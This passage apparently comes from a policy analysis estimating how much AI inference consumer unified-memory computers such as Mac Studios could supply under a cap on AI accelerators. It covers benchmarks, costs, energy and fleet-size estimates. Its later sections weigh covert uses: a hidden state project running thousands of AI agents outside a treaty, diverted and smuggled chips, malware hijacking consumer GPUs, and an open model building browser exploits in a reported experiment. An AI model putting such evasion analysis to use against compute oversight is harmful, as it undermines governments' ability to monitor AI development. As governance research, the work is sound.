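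They also checked whether each program's answers were as good as those from the same model running on an Nvidia A100, an older accelerator. The test was to sort 1,146 descriptions of supply-chain incidents into eight categories, with and without worked examples in the prompt.

| Program | Speed as requests increase | Memory use | Answers match the A100's |
|---|---|---|---|
| vllm-metal | 3.65 times as fast on chat, 2.71 on agent prompts | steady, about 35 GB on agent prompts | yes |
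| llama.cpp | fast on chat, middling on agent prompts | low and steady | yes |
| oMLX | roughly steady | grows but stays moderate | yes |
| Ollama | fast, especially on chat | steady but close to the recommended limit | not with worked examples |
| SGLang | falls | up to 61 GB | yes |
| vllm-mlx | falls | climbs | slightly worse without examples |
| mlx_lm | completes 2 of 100 agent requests at 16 | nearly triples on chat | yes |
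| mistral.rs | crashes at 16 | close to all 64 GB | too slow to test |
| Transformers | 1.23 times as fast on chat, too slow on agent prompts | 56 to 60 GB | yes |

Only vllm-metal more than doubled its throughput on both kinds of prompt. Ollama came within 1 percent of vllm-metal's throughput on chat with 16 requests, but it scored 0.45 on the sorting task with worked examples, compared with 0.74 on the A100. On prompts that called for tools, Ollama also produced about 254 tokens of empty output per request, which the speed test counted toward its speed.

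Some of the differences come from how programs combine prompts of unequal length. Several pad short prompts to match the longest one or process one prompt at a time while others wait. vllm-metal packs prompts together without padding and can process one user's prompt in the same pass that generates tokens for others. But Transformers has the same features and barely gained from serving requests together, so these features are not enough without efficient code.

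Zhang and colleagues ran the same benchmark on a DGX Spark. The next table gives output tokens per second for two newer models. The Mac ran vllm-metal, and the Spark ran vLLM or SGLang, whichever was faster with 16 requests.

| Model and prompts | M5 Pro, 1 request | M5 Pro, 16 requests | Spark, 1 request | Spark, 16 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, chat | 101 | 456 | 95 | 935 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, agent | 76 | 297 | 79 | 684 |
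| Gemma-4-E4B, chat | 24 | 152 | 17 | 239 |
| Gemma-4-E4B, agent | 21 | 64 | 16 | 226 |

With one request, the two machines were close, and the Mac was ahead with Gemma. The Spark produced 1.6 to 3.6 times as much output as the Mac with 16 requests at once. The machines differed in both hardware and software, so the results do not isolate the effect of either. llama.cpp also scaled poorly on the Spark, which suggests that much of the Spark's lead comes from Nvidia's more mature serving software. Better Mac software could close that part of the gap.

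Batching helped much less with a larger model. Zhang and colleagues also ran an 8-bit copy of Qwen3.8-27B on the M5 Pro with agent prompts averaging about 4,300 tokens. Serving four requests at once instead of one raised output by only 24 to 33 percent, to between 4.7 and 5.9 tokens a second depending on the program. The typical wait for the first word rose from 7 or 8 seconds to between 11 and 24. The chip spent most of the time reading prompts, and a single long prompt already keeps its arithmetic units busy. The team ran each of these tests once and had no Ultra chip to test.

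*Native LLM and MLLM Inference at Scale on Apple Silicon* (Barrios, 2026), an earlier study, reported more favorable results. It introduced vllm-mlx, one of the nine programs, which uses continuous batching. New requests join the batch between tokens and finished ones leave at once, so a short answer does not have to wait for a long one. On an M4 Max running a 4-bit Qwen3-0.6B, throughput rose from 441 tokens a second with one request to 1,642 with 16, a 3.7-fold increase. The abstract gives 4.3 times, but the detailed results do not support that figure. With the larger Qwen3-8B, throughput rose 2.6-fold.

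Barrios attributes the smaller gain to memory bandwidth, but that is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because batching reduces the demand on bandwidth. A more plausible cause is that MLX, on which vllm-mlx is built, is slow at multiplying for several tokens at once. At the rate Yemets and colleagues measured, a batch of eight speeds up that step only 1.6 times. The later benchmark also did not reproduce the result for Qwen3-0.6B. vllm-mlx slowed down under load, although the benchmark used a different chip, longer prompts and uncompressed parameters. With the newer Qwen3.5-0.8B, vllm-mlx sped up 3.3 times on chat.

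### One Mac Studio beside one accelerator

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b allows the most direct comparison, because it fits on one H100 and people have tested it on both kinds of hardware. It is a mixture-of-experts model with about 117 billion parameters, 5.1 billion of them active. *Running gpt-oss-120b on H100*, by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that continuously benchmarks accelerators, uses prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000. One H100 handles a total of 8,973 tokens a second when each user gets 50 tokens a second, and 2,558 when each user gets 200.

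These totals include both input and output tokens. Only one token in nine is output, so 8,973 tokens a second means about 1,000 output tokens and 8,000 input tokens. Comparing the H100's total with a Mac's output speed would overstate the H100's lead several times over.

The Mac figures come from users of oMLX, whose website collects their results. oMLX's *gpt-oss-120b-MXFP4-Q8* lists an M3 Ultra that, with short contexts, generated 74.5 tokens a second for one request, 147 across four and 187.6 across eight. It processed prompts at 631 to 694 tokens a second. oMLX also lists an M5 Max that generated 84.7 tokens a second for one request and 154.2 across four, slightly more than the M3 Ultra despite having less memory bandwidth.

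These figures allow an estimate for the workload that SemiAnalysis used:

1. The M3 Ultra reads an 8,192-token prompt at 693 tokens a second, which takes 11.8 seconds.
2. An 8,000-token context slows its writing for one user by 19 percent. If eight users lose the same share, the machine writes 152 tokens a second in total, and a 1,024-token answer takes up 6.7 seconds of its time.
3. Each request therefore takes 18.5 seconds of machine time, which comes to about 500 tokens a second, read and written.

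No comparable batching result exists for the M5 Ultra. If it writes 1.7 times as fast as the M3 Ultra and reads 2.5 times as fast, as in Viticci's review, it would handle about 1,060 tokens a second. If it reads at 4,100 tokens a second, as one owner measured with a model of similar active size, it would handle about 1,550. The accelerator figures in the table come from SemiAnalysis, and those for the B200 and AMD's MI355X are from its *Fastest GPU for gpt-oss-120b*.

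| Machine | Tokens/s, read and written | M5 Ultras needed to match it |
|---|---|---|
| M3 Ultra (estimate) | 500 | about 0.3 to 0.5 |
| M5 Ultra (estimate) | 1,060–1,550 | 1 |
| H100 | 8,973 | 6 to 8 |
| MI355X | 38,497 | 25 to 36 |
| B200 | 44,489 | 29 to 42 |

The estimate is generous to the Mac in one respect, because eight users of an M5 Ultra would each get about 32 tokens a second, not 50. With four users, each would get about 50, and an H100 would equal seven to ten M5 Ultras. However, the M3 Ultra's reading speed implies that it achieves only about 7 teraflops, a quarter of its peak, so later software may do considerably better.

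Software also causes large differences between accelerators. In another comparison, SemiAnalysis lists 52,037 tokens a second per chip for Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 linked chips, and 3,123 for AMD's older MI325X. Two or three M5 Ultras could match the MI325X. An analyst who converts a number of Macs into an equivalent number of accelerators therefore has to name both the accelerator and the workload. The ratio also applies only to models that fit on one accelerator, because a larger model needs several, which share the work but also spend time exchanging data.

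### What a million tokens cost

Benazir and Lin calculate the cost of hardware this way:

cost per million tokens = hardware cost per hour × 1,000,000 ÷ (tokens per second × 3,600)

These cost estimates spread the purchase price over two years, assume the machine is always busy with one request at a time, and leave out electricity. With a 4-bit Llama 3.3 70B, generating a million tokens cost $7.82 to $9.41 on an M2 Ultra and $6.92 to $7.53 on a PC with one Nvidia RTX A6000, a 48 GB workstation card. At 8 bits the model no longer fit on one card, and the Mac became cheaper at $11.95 to $13.52, compared with more than $45 on the one-card PC and about $20 on a PC with two cards.

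Those costs are high because nobody shared the machine. The estimate below is for gpt-oss-120b on the cheapest M5 Ultra, which has 96 GB of memory and costs $5,499, according to prices Tsai quotes. It assumes that the Mac lasts three years, draws 300 watts when busy and 10 when idle, and uses electricity at $0.15 per kilowatt-hour. Hardware then costs $0.21 an hour, and electricity adds $0.045 for each busy hour. The cheapest version probably has fewer graphics cores than the chips used for the speed estimates, so its true cost per token is likely somewhat higher.

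| Hardware and use | Cost per million tokens, read and written |
|---|---|
| M5 Ultra, eight requests at a time, all day | $0.05–0.07 |
| M5 Ultra, one user, one busy hour a day | $1.80–2.30 |
| Rented H100, fully used | $0.036–0.055 |
| Rented B200 or MI355X, fully used | about $0.011 |

The accelerator costs come from SemiAnalysis and are based on rental rates of $1.17 to $1.78 an hour for an H100. The price customers pay for a hosted model also has to cover idle hours, staff and profit. For this model and mix of reading and writing, a constantly busy Mac is cheaper than a hosted service that charges more than about 7 cents per million tokens. A Mac that works an hour a day is cheaper only if the service charges more than about $2.

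Idle time accounts for nearly all of the difference between the two Mac figures. For someone who already owns the machine for other work, the only added cost is electricity, about 2 cents per million tokens even with a single user. Existing Macs could therefore be worth running under a cap even if nobody would buy new ones for inference.

A cap would probably also raise the rental price of accelerators. A fully used M5 Ultra already costs about as much per token as an H100 rented at the upper end of the range. The B200 now rents for about $1.76 an hour by the same figures, and that price would have to rise four- to sixfold before new M5 Ultras could compete with it on this model.

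Larger models are more expensive to run because they need more memory. In oMLX's *DeepSeek-V4-Flash*, an M3 Ultra generated 35 tokens a second for one request and a combined 78.8 for four, using 142 GB. A 256 GB M5 Ultra costs $9,499 and might generate 134 tokens a second across four requests, at about $0.84 per million tokens, not counting the time to read prompts. The 512 GB version costs about $0.85 an hour over three years before electricity. Four H100s, the fewest that could hold DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 4.5 bits, rent for at least $4.68 an hour. For a few users who need a very large model, the Mac can be cheaper even though it generates far fewer tokens.

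### Energy per token

Published measurements of energy per token on Macs are scarce and not very reliable. *GreenBench* (Kannan, Firke and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.09 to 0.25 joules per token for five models of 3 to 9 billion parameters on an M4 Pro, but these figures assume that the whole computer draws 10 watts. The measured power, at most 0.47 watts for the CPU and GPU together, is implausibly low for a chip running a language model.

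Some of the reported speeds are also impossible. The team's 4-bit Qwen 2.5 takes up 4.7 GB and generated 96.9 tokens a second on short answers. Reading all the parameters once per token at that speed would require 455 GB a second of memory bandwidth, but the chip has only 273. The error may come from how the software times very short answers.

Kannan and colleagues conclude that the Mac uses 30 to 40 times less energy per token than data-center chips. But the H100 in their comparison serves only one user, drawing 400 watts to write 100 tokens a second, or 4 joules per token. A busy accelerator serves many users at once. At its rated maximum of 700 watts, the H100 in SemiAnalysis' test used about 0.08 joules per token read or written. The rest of the server and its cooling might double that. An M5 Ultra at 300 watts would use 0.19 to 0.28 joules per token on the same work, so it is probably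 less efficient than a busy H100, and far less efficient than a B200.

The Mac's advantage is in light use because it draws so little power when idle, as Geerling found with the M3 Ultra. An energy test by Tom's Hardware showed that long prompts reduce this advantage, even compared with other desktops.

### Which workloads suit a Mac

Agents that work in parallel on long documents are the hardest case for a Mac. oMLX lists an M3 Ultra that took almost 25 seconds to process a 16,000-token prompt for gpt-oss-120b. Its generation speed fell from 68 tokens a second with 1,000 tokens of context to 35 with 32,000. If an agent sent 16 separate prompts of 16,000 tokens at once, the machine would need more than six and a half minutes to process them all. An M5 Ultra that processed prompts 2.5 times as fast would still need over two and a half minutes. At the rate SemiAnalysis measured, an H100 would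 need about 33 seconds while also generating answers for other users.

Reusing the KV cache helps when prompts start with the same text. In a test by Barrios, keeping the cache for a shared opening of 512 tokens cut the wait for the first word from 245 to 42 milliseconds. If the 16 prompts shared their first 15,000 tokens, the M3 Ultra would have to process about 37,000 tokens instead of 262,000, and could finish in under a minute. The gain disappears if each agent reads a different document.

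A Mac does much better with a handful of people who ask short questions at different times, especially if they cannot send their data to an outside company. It also suits long jobs that nobody is waiting for, such as summarizing a backlog of confidential records overnight. Such a queue can keep eight requests in progress for hours, and the cost per token approaches the 5 to 7 cents of a fully used machine only under that kind of sustained load.

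## Estimating the capacity of all such machines together

Together, all the unified-memory computers with at least 64 GB could plausibly do about as much AI work as 4,200 H100s. That is less than 0.01% of what the world's accelerators can do. Their true capacity could be about 20 times lower or 25 times higher, mainly because nobody knows how much time owners would let their machines spend on AI.

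The estimate multiplies four inputs:

fleet capacity = machines in use × share with enough memory × share available for AI work × useful throughput of each

### How many machines there are

A 64 GB machine can hold a dense model with 70 billion parameters at 4.5 bits each, so 64 GB is a reasonable minimum for a machine that matters under a cap. Such machines are hard to count because Apple stopped publishing unit sales in 2018, and neither AMD nor Nvidia reports sales of its unified-memory machines separately. The inputs below are therefore assumptions, except where a source is named.

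If Apple has sold about 25 million Macs a year since it introduced its own chips in late 2020, it has sold about 150 million in total. If owners have retired a fifth of those, about 120 million remain in use.

The share with at least 64 GB is much less certain, and 2 percent, or about 2.4 million Macs, is a guess. If the Mac Studio accounts for 1 percent of Mac sales, Apple has sold about 1.2 million Mac Studios since 2022, and perhaps half have 64 GB or more. The other 1.8 million Macs would then have to be mostly expensive MacBook Pros, which is plausible. AMD and Nvidia machines might add 400,000.

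Recent growth in Mac sales is poor evidence about this group because it came from the MacBook Neo, Apple's low-cost laptop. Mac shipments rose 10.1 percent in the second quarter of 2026 while the whole PC market shrank by 4.9 percent, according to iClarified's *Apple Mac Shipments Defy Global PC Slump With 10% Growth* (2026).

Reports conflict on how much AI explains demand for the larger desktops. *Apple Caught Off Guard by AI Demand for Mac Mini and Mac* (Charlton, 2026) relays a report by The Information that Apple launched its new desktops early because business demand for AI hardware was unexpectedly strong. *Why AI is driving demand for Mac mini and Mac Studio* (AppleInsider, 2026) disputes that AI work explains why Macs are selling so fast, though it agrees that AI gives businesses reasons to buy them. Neither article establishes how many buyers run large models.

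Most machines in the group probably have 64 to 128 GB of memory. Of the eleven large open models compared earlier, only Qwen3.8-Flash-Next fits in 128 GB. If 5 percent of the machines have 256 GB or more, about 140,000 worldwide could each hold one of the stronger open models.

### How much of their time is available

The share of machine time available for AI work depends on how many owners take part and how many hours a day their machines run it. In the central case, a fifth of owners take part and their machines work six hours a day, which gives 5 percent of all machine time. The low case assumes a tenth of owners and 2.4 hours, or 1 percent. The high case assumes half of owners and 12 hours, or 25 percent.

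The central case implies that 560,000 high-memory machines regularly run models, which is probably too high for today. Zhang and colleagues counted hundreds of thousands of installations of the main programs a year, but that count included Macs with any amount of memory. It also came from a single software installer and excluded people who download the programs directly, so it does not rule out the central case.

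A cap could raise participation. If hosted AI became scarce and expensive, owners could earn money by renting out idle machines, and businesses would have more reason to keep theirs busy. But most high-memory Macs are likely to be laptops, which people carry around, close and run on batteries.

### Low, central and high cases

The last input is each machine's useful throughput as a fraction of an H100's on the same work. An M3 Ultra does 0.056 of an H100's work, by the earlier estimate for gpt-oss-120b. A typical machine in the group has about half the M3 Ultra's memory bandwidth and somewhat less arithmetic speed, so the central case uses 0.03.

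| Input | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macs with Apple chips in use | 100 million | 120 million | 140 million |
| Share with at least 64 GB | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| AMD and Nvidia machines with at least 64 GB | 0.1 million | 0.4 million | 1 million |
| All machines with at least 64 GB | 1.1 million | 2.8 million | 8 million |
| Share of machine time available | 1% | 5% | 25% |
| H100s per machine | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
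| Fleet capacity in H100s | 220 | 4,200 | 100,000 |

The available share contributes the most uncertainty, varying by a factor of 25 between the low and high cases, compared with about 7 for the number of machines and 2.5 for throughput. A good survey of how owners use their computers would therefore narrow the range more than better sales figures would. The inputs are unlikely to all be at their high values at once, so 100,000 H100s is closer to an upper bound than to a forecast.

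If every machine in the central case ran all day, the fleet would equal 84,000 H100s. This number measures the hardware's capacity, regardless of how the owners use it.

The 64 GB minimum excludes nearly all Macs, which together have more computing power than the machines it includes. If each has roughly 0.004 of an H100's computing power, 118 million ordinary Macs running all day would equal about 470,000 H100s. However, they can hold only small models, and most are laptops. If 1 percent of their time were available, they would add about 4,700 H100s, slightly more than the central estimate for machines with at least 64 GB. For an analyst concerned about small models, including them would therefore roughly double the central estimate.

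Gaming graphics cards are another source of capacity. An RTX 5090 has about a fifth of an H100's arithmetic speed, so a million of them would have nearly four times the arithmetic speed of all 2.8 million unified-memory machines. *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, lists obstacles to using such cards for large AI workloads, including driver software, the cards' shape and license terms that forbid data-center use, but judges them manageable with a substantial engineering effort. A rule written only for Macs could miss most of the consumer computing capacity.

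### The stock of AI accelerators

Epoch AI estimates that chip companies had sold accelerators equal to roughly 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. About 16 million were running, assuming chips take three months to go from sale to operation. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million.

The stock has since grown quickly. Epoch AI finds that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that pace held through 2026, the total sold would reach about 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year, with about 40 million running. Recent shipments are consistent with this extrapolation. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom alone shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of TPUs, the accelerators it makes with Google, in the third quarter of 2026. That is more than 20 times the capacity of the central fleet running all day.

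H100-equivalents based on arithmetic understate how much inference newer chips can do. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The 4.6-fold estimate uses an index, introduced in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026), that accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic.

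Dividing 4.6 by 2.6 gives about 1.8 times as much inference per unit of arithmetic as a year earlier. If the average unit at that time performed like an H100, the 40 million units now running do as much inference as about 70 million H100s. The adjustment is crude, but it is consistent with the gpt-oss-120b test, in which a B200 handled five times as many tokens as an H100.

Some of these chips train models or run experiments instead of serving users. If only half of them do inference, every consumer share below would double, but the conclusions would not change.

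### The consumer share by four measures

The next table compares the 2.8 million machines of the central case with the accelerators running at the end of 2026. It assumes every consumer machine runs all day, and that a typical one has 90 GB of memory, 400 GB/s of bandwidth and 20 teraflops of arithmetic speed.

| Measure | All 2.8 million machines | Accelerators | Machines as a share of accelerators |
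|---|---|---|---|
| Memory capacity | 250 million GB | 3.2 billion GB | 8% |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.1 million TB/s | 140 million TB/s | 0.8% |
| Arithmetic speed | 57,000 H100-equivalents | 40 million H100-equivalents | 0.14% |
| Batched throughput | 84,000 H100s | 70 million H100s | 0.12% |

The estimate of the accelerators' memory capacity assumes 80 GB per H100-equivalent. The bandwidth estimate is based on Epoch AI's estimate that the five largest chip designers had shipped a total of 68 to 75 million TB/s. Dividing 70 million TB/s by the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 gives 3.5 TB/s each, close to the H100's 3.35 TB/s. Multiplying 3.5 TB/s by the 40 million H100-equivalents now running gives 140 million TB/s.

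With 5 percent of machine time available, the share of batched throughput falls from 0.12 to 0.006 percent.

The measures disagree because consumer machines combine memory, bandwidth and arithmetic speed in different proportions from accelerators. The typical machine has slightly more memory than an H100, but an eighth of the bandwidth and a fiftieth of the arithmetic speed. Converting these machines to H100 equivalents by memory therefore overstates their combined arithmetic speed by a factor of about 65.

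Epoch AI describes total bandwidth as a rough proxy for the world's capacity to serve AI models. It works reasonably well for comparing accelerators, because they have broadly similar ratios of arithmetic speed to bandwidth. An H100 has about 300 teraflops per TB/s, while the typical consumer machine has 50. For batched work, bandwidth therefore overstates the consumer machine's contribution about sixfold relative to an H100's.

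Batched throughput is the best measure of how much inference a cap would leave uncounted, because it is closest to how people would use scarce hardware.

All four shares would differ between countries. The *AI chips* page reports that 72 percent of AI computing capacity since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. The remaining 18 percent would be equivalent to about 13 million H100s by throughput. If half of the consumer machines are also outside those two countries and ran all day, they would equal 0.3 percent of the accelerator capacity there. The share could be much higher in a country with many Macs and almost no data centers.

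### The share under a cap

A cap that froze the stock of accelerators at its present level would leave these shares unchanged at first, but would keep them from shrinking because the stock would no longer grow every year. If the consumer fleet's capacity then doubled annually, it would take almost 11 years to rise from 0.006 to 10 percent of the accelerators' capacity. Whether manufacturers could sustain that growth depends on memory and chip production.

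A cap that removed chips would have a larger effect. The table shows consumer capacity as a percentage of the accelerators that remain.

| Accelerators remaining | Their throughput in H100s | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 70 million | 0.0003% | 0.006% | 0.14% |
| Half | 35 million | 0.0006% | 0.012% | 0.3% |
| A tenth | 7 million | 0.003% | 0.06% | 1.4% |
| A hundredth | 700,000 | 0.03% | 0.6% | 14% |

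In the central case, consumer machines would equal a tenth of the remaining accelerators' capacity only once those accelerators fell to 42,000 H100s, or 0.06 percent of today's stock. In the high case, they would reach a tenth when about 1.4 percent of the stock remained.

These percentages hold owners' behavior constant, which is unrealistic under a severe cap. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla 2026) finds that demand for tokens already appears to be growing much faster than supply. A freeze would therefore raise prices soon, and a deep cut would raise them a lot. If higher prices led owners to make 25 percent of the central fleet available instead of 5 percent, its available capacity would rise to the equivalent of 21,000 H100s, or 3 percent of a stock reduced to a hundredth of its present size.

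Consumer machines therefore make up a negligible share of total capacity under a freeze or a moderate cut, and a significant share only if governments remove nearly all accelerators. For some uses, though, total capacity is the wrong measure, because one machine can be enough for a determined person, while other projects need thousands under one organization's control.

### One person running a capable model

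One person with a single 512 GB Mac Studio can run models that are six months to a year behind the best closed models, and no cap on accelerators would change that.

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled experiment in which the open model GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. The model studied security patches that had not yet reached users and worked out how to exploit the flaws they fixed. GLM-5.3 fits on one 512 GB Mac Studio at 4.5 bits.

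The same work would be slow on a Mac Studio. Suppose $1,000 buys a billion tokens, a tenth of them written by the model:

1. GLM-5.3 has 40 billion active parameters, so an M5 Ultra that achieves 62 teraflops reads about 775 tokens a second. Reading 900 million tokens takes 13 days.
2. At half its decode ceiling, the machine writes about 27 tokens a second. Writing 100 million tokens takes 43 days.

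One attack would take about eight weeks on one Mac, or under five days on a dozen. Reusing the KV cache or running several attempts at once would shorten these times. The price per token is an assumption, and a 4-bit copy might perform worse than the model in the experiment. Even so, having to use consumer hardware would delay an attacker of this kind by weeks but not stop them. So a cap on accelerators is a weak defense against misuse by individuals once a capable model's parameters are public.

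### A firm replacing hosted AI

A firm's needs depend on how heavily its staff use AI. A company with 1,000 employees who each use 2 million tokens a day, mostly for agents that read long documents or code, would use 2 billion tokens in an eight-hour working day.

An M5 Ultra running gpt-oss-120b handles an estimated 1,060 to 1,550 tokens a second, or 31 to 45 million in eight hours. The company would need 45 to 66 machines. They would cost about $250,000 to $360,000 at $5,499 each for the cheapest version, or at most $360 per employee. About eight H100s could do the same work.

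A stronger model such as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash would cost much more to run, because it has about three times as many active parameters and needs 512 GB at 4.5 bits. If speed falls in proportion, the company would need roughly 140 to 200 machines at $22,299 each, or $3.1 to $4.5 million in total. Many firms could afford the stronger model for a few hundred staff who need it most and use a smaller model for the rest.

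Reliability could be a bigger obstacle than price. Only three of the nine Mac serving programs met Zhang and colleagues' requirements for completing requests, matching the reference answers and supporting new models. In April 2026, a minor update to Apple's MLX software broke three of the programs, and one remained broken after the first round of fixes. A company that depended on its Macs would need staff to test updates before installing them.

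Consumer machines could therefore soften a cap's effect for individual firms, especially those with modest needs or confidential data, but not for the whole economy. A thousand firms of this size would need 45,000 to 66,000 M5 Ultras even with the lighter model, and under the assumption above, Apple sells about 250,000 Mac Studios of all kinds a year.

### A hidden workforce of AI agents

Some advocates of a cap worry most about a secret project that uses thousands of AI agents to do AI research. Plan A, a proposal for the United States and China to agree to slow AI development, provides a useful yardstick. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes the plan as a scenario in which the two countries reach a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040.

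Even a well-enforced agreement would miss some chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports the group's estimate that governments could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips, using customer records and the conspicuous size and power use of data centers. In its analysis of covert projects, the group estimates that a competent Chinese effort begun a year before the deal could divert 0.1 to 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power (80 percent confidence interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so the range is 200,000 to 2.8 million. The scenario's hidden project has about 500,000.

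Between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the throughput of today's accelerators is equivalent to 70,000 to 980,000 H100s. The central estimate for the consumer fleet, 4,200, is far below that range, and would reach the bottom of it only if every machine ran all day for the same project. The high estimate, 100,000, is just inside the range, but those machines also belong to millions of people. A secret project could not openly recruit their owners, and malware that took over the graphics processors would slow the machines and drain their batteries, so many owners would notice.

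A state could buy new machines instead. Matching 70,000 H100s would take 420,000 to 560,000 M5 Ultras, which would cost $2.3 to $3.1 billion and draw 126 to 168 megawatts while running. A government could afford that, but it would have to obtain about two years of Mac Studio production (on the assumption above) without Apple or foreign intelligence services noticing.

Smuggling accelerators looks easier than amassing consumer computers. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025 despite US export controls. The median estimate, 660,000, is nearly eight times the capacity of the entire central fleet running all day. A hidden state project using missing accelerators is therefore a much larger concern than one using consumer computers.

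One H100 running gpt-oss-120b can serve about 20 agents at 50 tokens a second each. At that rate, the central fleet could support 84,000 agents. That is far below Stewart's (2026) upper estimate, in *The Epoch Brief*, of nearly 2 billion agents that could soon exist worldwide if they ran on cheap models.

The number of agents is much lower for a stronger model such as GLM-5.3, which needs about eight times as much computation per token and could plausibly run only on the 140,000 or so machines with the most memory. If each is equivalent to 0.08 of an H100 and is used 5 percent of the time, together they could support about 1,400 agents. One organization that owned 10,000 such machines and ran them all day could support about 2,000 agents. Buying that many machines with 512 GB of memory would cost around $220 million.

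Whether 2,000 agents are dangerous depends on what they can do. If a secret project has to keep pace with legal ones, its share of the world's computing power matters most, and a few thousand agents on an older model would fall behind. If some fixed amount of research is enough to produce a dangerous system, the absolute number of agents matters more, and better open models will reduce the hardware required. AI research also needs computing power for experiments and training, and these machines are less suited to that work than to inference.

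### Generating data for reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning improves a model by having it attempt many tasks, scoring the attempts, and adjusting its parameters to make successful behavior more likely. Producing the attempts is inference, and it can take up much of the computing time. This suits scattered machines better than most workloads do because the attempts are independent of one another, nobody is waiting for an answer, and a computer can run several attempts at once.

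An M3 Ultra running gpt-oss-120b generated 188 tokens a second while handling eight short requests at a time. A typical machine in the fleet might generate 90 with a model that requires similar work per token and fits in its memory. In the central case, 5 percent of machine time equals 140,000 machines running all day, which together would generate 12.6 million tokens a second, or about 1.1 trillion a day. An M5 Ultra might generate 320 tokens a second, so a single organization with 1,000 of them would produce about 28 billion a day, or a trillion in five weeks. A trillion tokens is an illustrative amount, but would be a substantial dataset for training a model of this size.

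The main technical difficulty is sending each machine new copies of the model as its parameters change during training. A model with 117 billion parameters takes up 66 GB at 4.5 bits per parameter, and downloading it over a home connection of 100 megabits a second takes almost an hour and a half. Developers can update the machines less often, but the attempts then come from an outdated version of the model, which makes training less efficient if the versions differ too much. Developers would also have to check work from computers they do not control, since a faulty machine or dishonest owner could return bad data.

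One organization with its own machines avoids most of these problems, because it can use a fast local network and trust the results. It would still need accelerators, or a great deal of time, to update the parameters. Under a cap, the most likely arrangement is therefore that uncounted Macs generate the attempts and a small number of legal accelerators do the training. A developer that had been using most of its capped chips to generate attempts could then train more with the same allowance, even though the Macs would be a very small share of the world total.

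## How far supply could grow if AI accelerators were capped

A cap would give people more reason to buy consumer machines, but factories could make only enough of them to replace a small part of the lost accelerator capacity. If the silicon for Nvidia's B200 accelerators went into M5 Ultra Macs instead, the Macs would do perhaps 5 to 7 percent of the B200s' work on gpt-oss-120b. Production would also be slow to rise. Even without a cap, Apple could not meet demand for desktop Macs through most of 2026.

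### How high token prices would have to go

If demand for AI kept growing under a cap, hosted tokens would become more expensive, and substitutes that used to cost too much would become worth buying. Idle machines that people already own would come into use first. New machines become worthwhile at a higher price:

price rise needed = cost per token on a new Mac ÷ hosted price today

The cheapest M5 Ultra costs $5,499, or about $5.00 a day over three years. Running gpt-oss-120b for eight hours a day adds $0.40 a day in electricity. Serving eight requests at a time, the machine reads and writes 31 to 45 million tokens in those hours, at a cost of 12 to 17 cents per million. If a hosted service charges 3 cents per million, about three times what the tokens cost on a rented and fully used B200, its price would have to rise four- to sixfold before the Mac was cheaper.

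The answer depends mostly on how busy the Mac is.

| Use of the Mac | Cost per million tokens | Hosted price must rise to |
|---|---|---|
| Already owned, one user, electricity only | about 2 cents | no rise needed |
| New, eight requests at a time, all day | 5–7 cents | about twice today's |
| New, eight requests at a time, eight hours a day | 12–17 cents | 4 to 6 times today's |
| New, one user, one hour a day | $1.80–2.30 | 60 to 77 times today's |

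The 3-cent price is an assumption, and at 6 cents all the multiples would halve. Hosted prices would have to rise more for larger models, because the buyer also has to pay for more memory. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash takes about three times as much computation per token as gpt-oss-120b, and the 512 GB Mac that holds it costs four times as much as the Mac for gpt-oss-120b. Kept busy all day, the 512 GB Mac would produce a million tokens for roughly 50 to 73 cents. With the same markup, a hosted service would charge about 10 cents, so its price would have to rise five- to sevenfold.

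These figures also assume that Mac prices don't change. If a rush of buyers doubled the price of the cheapest M5 Ultra, even a machine busy all day would need hosted prices to rise three- or fourfold instead of twofold.

### The Mac shortage of 2026

A similar rush happened in 2026. Apple withdrew the 512 GB Mac Studio in March. By 1 May its website listed several other desktop configurations as "currently unavailable", and some of the rest would take weeks or months to ship, according to Ars Technica's *Apple may take "several months" to catch up* (2026). On an earnings call on 30 April, Tim Cook, then Apple's CEO, partly attributed the shortages to demand from people who wanted to run AI agents. He said that demand was growing faster than Apple had expected and that supply might need several months to catch up, according to iGeeksBlog's *Apple reportedly moved up Mac mini and Mac Studio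 launch*.

Machines with extra memory were the hardest to get. In May, The Next Web (2026) singled out the 64 GB and 96 GB versions. By the end of that month, even simple memory upgrades meant long delays, which Bloomberg reporter Mark Gurman called unprecedented, according to iClarified's *Mac mini and Mac Studio Shortages Grow* (2026). *Apple Mac Mini and Mac Studio Face Supply Shortages* (Blake, 2026) gives waits of nine to ten weeks for a Mac Studio in some regions and up to 12 weeks for some Mac minis, but it cites no source for these figures, so they are only a rough guide.

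Mac prices rose in steps. In May, Apple stopped selling the $599 Mac mini, leaving $799 as the model's lowest price (Welch and Gurman, 2026). *Tim Cook's last quarter as Apple CEO* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Apple raised Mac and iPad prices in June, citing the memory shortage. The M6 Mac mini, released in August, starts at $899. Tsai quotes an Ars Technica reviewer who put the increases across the new Mac Studio line at 25 percent or more.

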